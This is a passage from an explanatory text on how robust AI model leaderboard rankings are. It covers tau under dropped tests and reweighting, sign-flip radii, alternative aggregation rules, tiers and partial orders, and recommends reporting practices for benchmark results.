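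Tau can stay high even when the leader changes. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a leaderboard that averaged the scores of 4,576 language models on six tests. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946, yet the leader dropped to fourth place. Most pairs of models in such a large pool are easy to order, so they keep tau high even if the leaders change places. One should therefore report the new leader alongside tau.

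Removing a single data set matters more in small benchmarks. Two of the leaderboards Oh examined, one for speech recognition and one for classifying data in tables, have only eight data sets each. With eight, a pair's order fails his 20% threshold only if removing one data set overturns it. That was the case for 32% of the pairs on the speech leaderboard and 52% on the other.

This check still understates how much the ranking could change with a new set of games. The ranking from all ten games and the ranking with one game removed share nine games, so they are bound to be similar. The DECE comparison between the ranking on nine games and the ranking on the tenth alone, which gave an average tau of 0.664, is closer to the situation of someone picking an agent for a game outside the benchmark.

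### Changing the weights

Leaving out a game sets its weight to zero. Designers can also make smaller changes, such as counting chess for 15% instead of 10%. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests and checked whether the leader under equal weights still came first. They used a parameter $\alpha$ of the sampling distribution to vary how far the weights could stray from equality. The middle column below gives the standard deviation of a single test's weight around its average of 16.7%.

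| $\alpha$ | Spread of each weight | Draws in which the leader changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.8 points | 12% |
| 5 | 6.7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 14.1 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29.5 points | 63% |

With $\alpha=1$, every possible set of weights is equally likely, and 23 different models came first in at least one draw. The equal-weight leader ranked only 441st on the mathematics test, so it unsurprisingly lost when that test had a large weight.

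The 38% figure needs some care because some draws put most of the weight on one test, which few designers would defend, and because the pool of 4,576 models contains many near-copies that can replace one another at the top. The 12% figure is more worrying because it comes from weights that most people would consider reasonable.

For two particular agents, one can calculate the smallest change that would reverse their order. Huang calls it the sign-flip radius. If $w_j$ are the current weights and $d_j$ is A's lead over B in game $j$, it is

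$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} |v_j-w_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j d_j \le 0,$$

where the new weights $v_j$ can't be negative and must add up to one. To find it, take weight from the game in which A's lead is largest and give it to the game in which B's lead is largest. When the first game has no weight left, continue with A's next-largest lead. Half of the radius is the amount of weight moved.

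GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 0.21 places on *Orak*'s average ranks. It is 7.5 places ahead in Baba Is You and five places behind in Street Fighter III, so each percentage point of weight moved from Baba Is You to Street Fighter III shrinks its overall lead by 0.125 places, and moving 1.7 points produces a tie. Nobody could justify the current weights that precisely, so the lead means little.

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o-mini holds up under large changes to the weights. GPT-4o-mini ranks higher only in StarCraft II, which would have to make up 53% of the total weight before the two models tied. This calculation treats the ranks as exact, so a large radius shows only that the weights don't explain the lead, which could still be due to luck.

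### Recalculating under other rules

Plomecka and colleagues compared Game Arena's main rule, a Bradley–Terry fit that gives all games equal weight, with six alternatives. The table shows how many of the 741 model pairs each alternative reverses, and how closely it agrees with the main ranking in the current edition and in the earlier 23-model edition.

| Alternative rule | Pairs reversed | Tau, 39 models | Tau, 23 models | Largest move in places |
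| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weight per pair of models | 22 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 4 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weight per category of games | 30 | 0.919 | 0.937 | 4 |
| Mean of the win probabilities fitted in each game | 22 | 0.941 | 0.968 | 3 |
| Mean of the observed win rates in each game | 31 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 4 |
| Average rank | 23 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 4 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weight per match | 20 | 0.946 | 0.921 | 5 |

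Average rank does well in the current edition, where it reverses 3% of the pairs and keeps the same top five. In the 23-model edition, it had the lowest agreement of the six, with a tau of 0.889. It reversed 14 of the 253 pairs (5.5%) but again kept the same top five. The two editions differ in both models and software, so they don't show that average rank improves as the pool grows.

The top four models are the same under the main rule and five of the alternatives. When each category has equal weight, GPT-5.5 replaces GPT-6 Astra in fourth place.

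This agreement suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on how the results are combined. It can't reveal a problem with the games or the matches, because all seven rules use the same ones. If the ten games favoured one developer's models, every rule would probably rank those models too high. Disagreement is more informative, because a table that gives different winners under several defensible rules doesn't establish a winner. In *Orak*, for example, Gemini-2.5-pro leads by mean score and by Formula 1 points, while GPT-5 leads by median score and in a majority vote of the games.

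Anyone who runs this check should also publish all the results, because with seven rules to choose from, a developer can often find one that favours its own model.

### How many pairs the data can order

After these checks, it helps to count how many pairs of agents the evidence separates. In Game Arena, each of the five ways of grouping the matches separates 691 to 695 of the 741 pairs, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. The ranking reliably distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it usually doesn't distinguish a model from the next one down. For example, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash hold places 16 to 18 with ratings of 201.7, 201.4 and 201.4.

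Huang proposes a procedure for deciding whether a leaderboard supports the claim that one agent is better than another. It begins by stating which mix of tasks the claim is about, and then applies these checks in order:

1. If one of the agents has no results for part of that mix, the comparison is "unsupported".
2. If experts and an automatic judge pick different winners, it is "verifier-sensitive".
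3. If the interval for the difference includes zero, or the difference is below two percentage points, it is "underpowered".
4. If the chosen mix of tasks changes the conclusion, it is "target-sensitive".
5. Otherwise it is "stable".

Huang applied this to the top ten entries of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. The published score counts every task equally, and he asked what would happen if every project counted equally instead. Of the 45 pairs of entries, five were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. When he widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, none of the pairs had a clear winner.

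Huang warns that more data may not settle a comparison labelled "underpowered". Two agents whose true difference is one point would get this label no matter how many tasks they attempted. Weighting projects equally also makes the scores noisier, because a project with few tasks then counts as much as one with many. The finding of no clear leader is still hard to dismiss, since Xu and colleagues kept the original weights and found the same.

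Automatic judges are a problem for games without a built-in score. On the web tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when experts labeled the results, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini did. Game benchmarks usually avoid this problem because the rules determine the winner.

### Tiers and partial orders

A numbered list gives every agent a separate place, even when the data can't justify one. Tiers are a simple alternative. Xu and colleagues build them from each agent's rank interval, which contains at least 80% of the agent's ranks in the resamples. They go down the leaderboard and add each agent to the current tier as long as all the intervals in that tier share at least one rank. An agent whose interval doesn't fit starts a new tier.

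Xu and colleagues examined 14 benchmarks and found that 12 had more than one model in the top tier. On one of them, SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries share the top tier.

Agents in different tiers can still have overlapping rank intervals, so a difference in tier is weaker evidence of a difference in skill than it seems. Suppose the rank intervals of four agents are 1–3 for A, 1–4 for B, 2–5 for C and 4–6 for D. A, B and C form a tier because they share ranks 2 and 3, and D starts the next one. But D's interval overlaps with both B's and C's, so the data may not show that either is better than D.

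A partial order avoids these lines. It places one agent above another only when the evidence supports it and leaves all other pairs open. If A is clearly better than C, but B can't be separated from either, the partial order only places A above C. In *Orak*, the Nemenyi test orders 32 of the 105 pairs of models and leaves the other 73 open.

*Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) summarizes this as the share of all possible complete rankings that are compatible with the partial order. If the data only place A above C, three of the six possible rankings of three agents are compatible, so the share is one half. It would be 1 if the data ordered no pair, and one sixth if they ordered every pair.

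Pairs of agents can also remain unranked because the agents are good at different things, which more data won't change. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compared three methods of training neural networks on eight problems, by speed and by quality of the result. On each problem, they placed one method above another only if it was better on one criterion and no worse on the other. This gave eight partial orders, and they calculated how typical each one was. The outlier came from predicting the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest method beat two refinements of it.

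The same rule can compare agents across games, by placing A above B only if A does at least as well in every game and better in one. It orders no pair among the six strongest models in *Orak*. The rule is strict, since a single bad game is enough to leave a pair unordered, and it ignores noise. But it identifies the claims that don't depend on how the games are weighted, such as GPT-5's lead over Llama-3.2-1B.

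Rodemann and Blocher suggest that designers could use outliers to decide which problems to remove. For a benchmark of general ability, that could be a mistake. A game that produces an unusual ranking may be noisy, or it may be the only one that tests a particular skill. Repeating its runs would help show which is true.

A partial order is harder to read than a ranked list, and a buyer who needs one agent still has to choose. The buyer can use price or speed to choose among agents that the data don't separate.

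### What to publish with a ranking

Readers can repeat most of these checks themselves if the authors publish enough. A ranking across games should come with:

- **Scores for each game**, unrounded, with the result of every run. For matches, this means the full table of results between each pair.
- **The number of runs**, with the opponents, the seat order and any runs that crashed.
- **The pool**, including each agent's version and software, the date, and how many entries come from the same developer.
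- **The rules for ties and missing results**, with the reason for every gap.
- **The weights**, any reference scores used for rescaling, and whether the authors fixed them before seeing the results.
- **Intervals**, with a statement of whether they cover the luck of the runs, the choice of games or both.

Xu and colleagues would also report the estimated probability that each agent holds each place. With only a few games, a table showing which agent leads when each game is removed is probably more useful, because readers won't mistake it for a precise probability.

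The wording of the claim should match this evidence. When a lead is narrow or inconsistent, Oh recommends phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" over "state-of-the-art", and suggests giving the win rate and the size of the lead alongside. For *Orak*, an accurate claim would be that Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-5 share the best average rank over 12 games, but the data don't establish that either is better than any of the next seven models.
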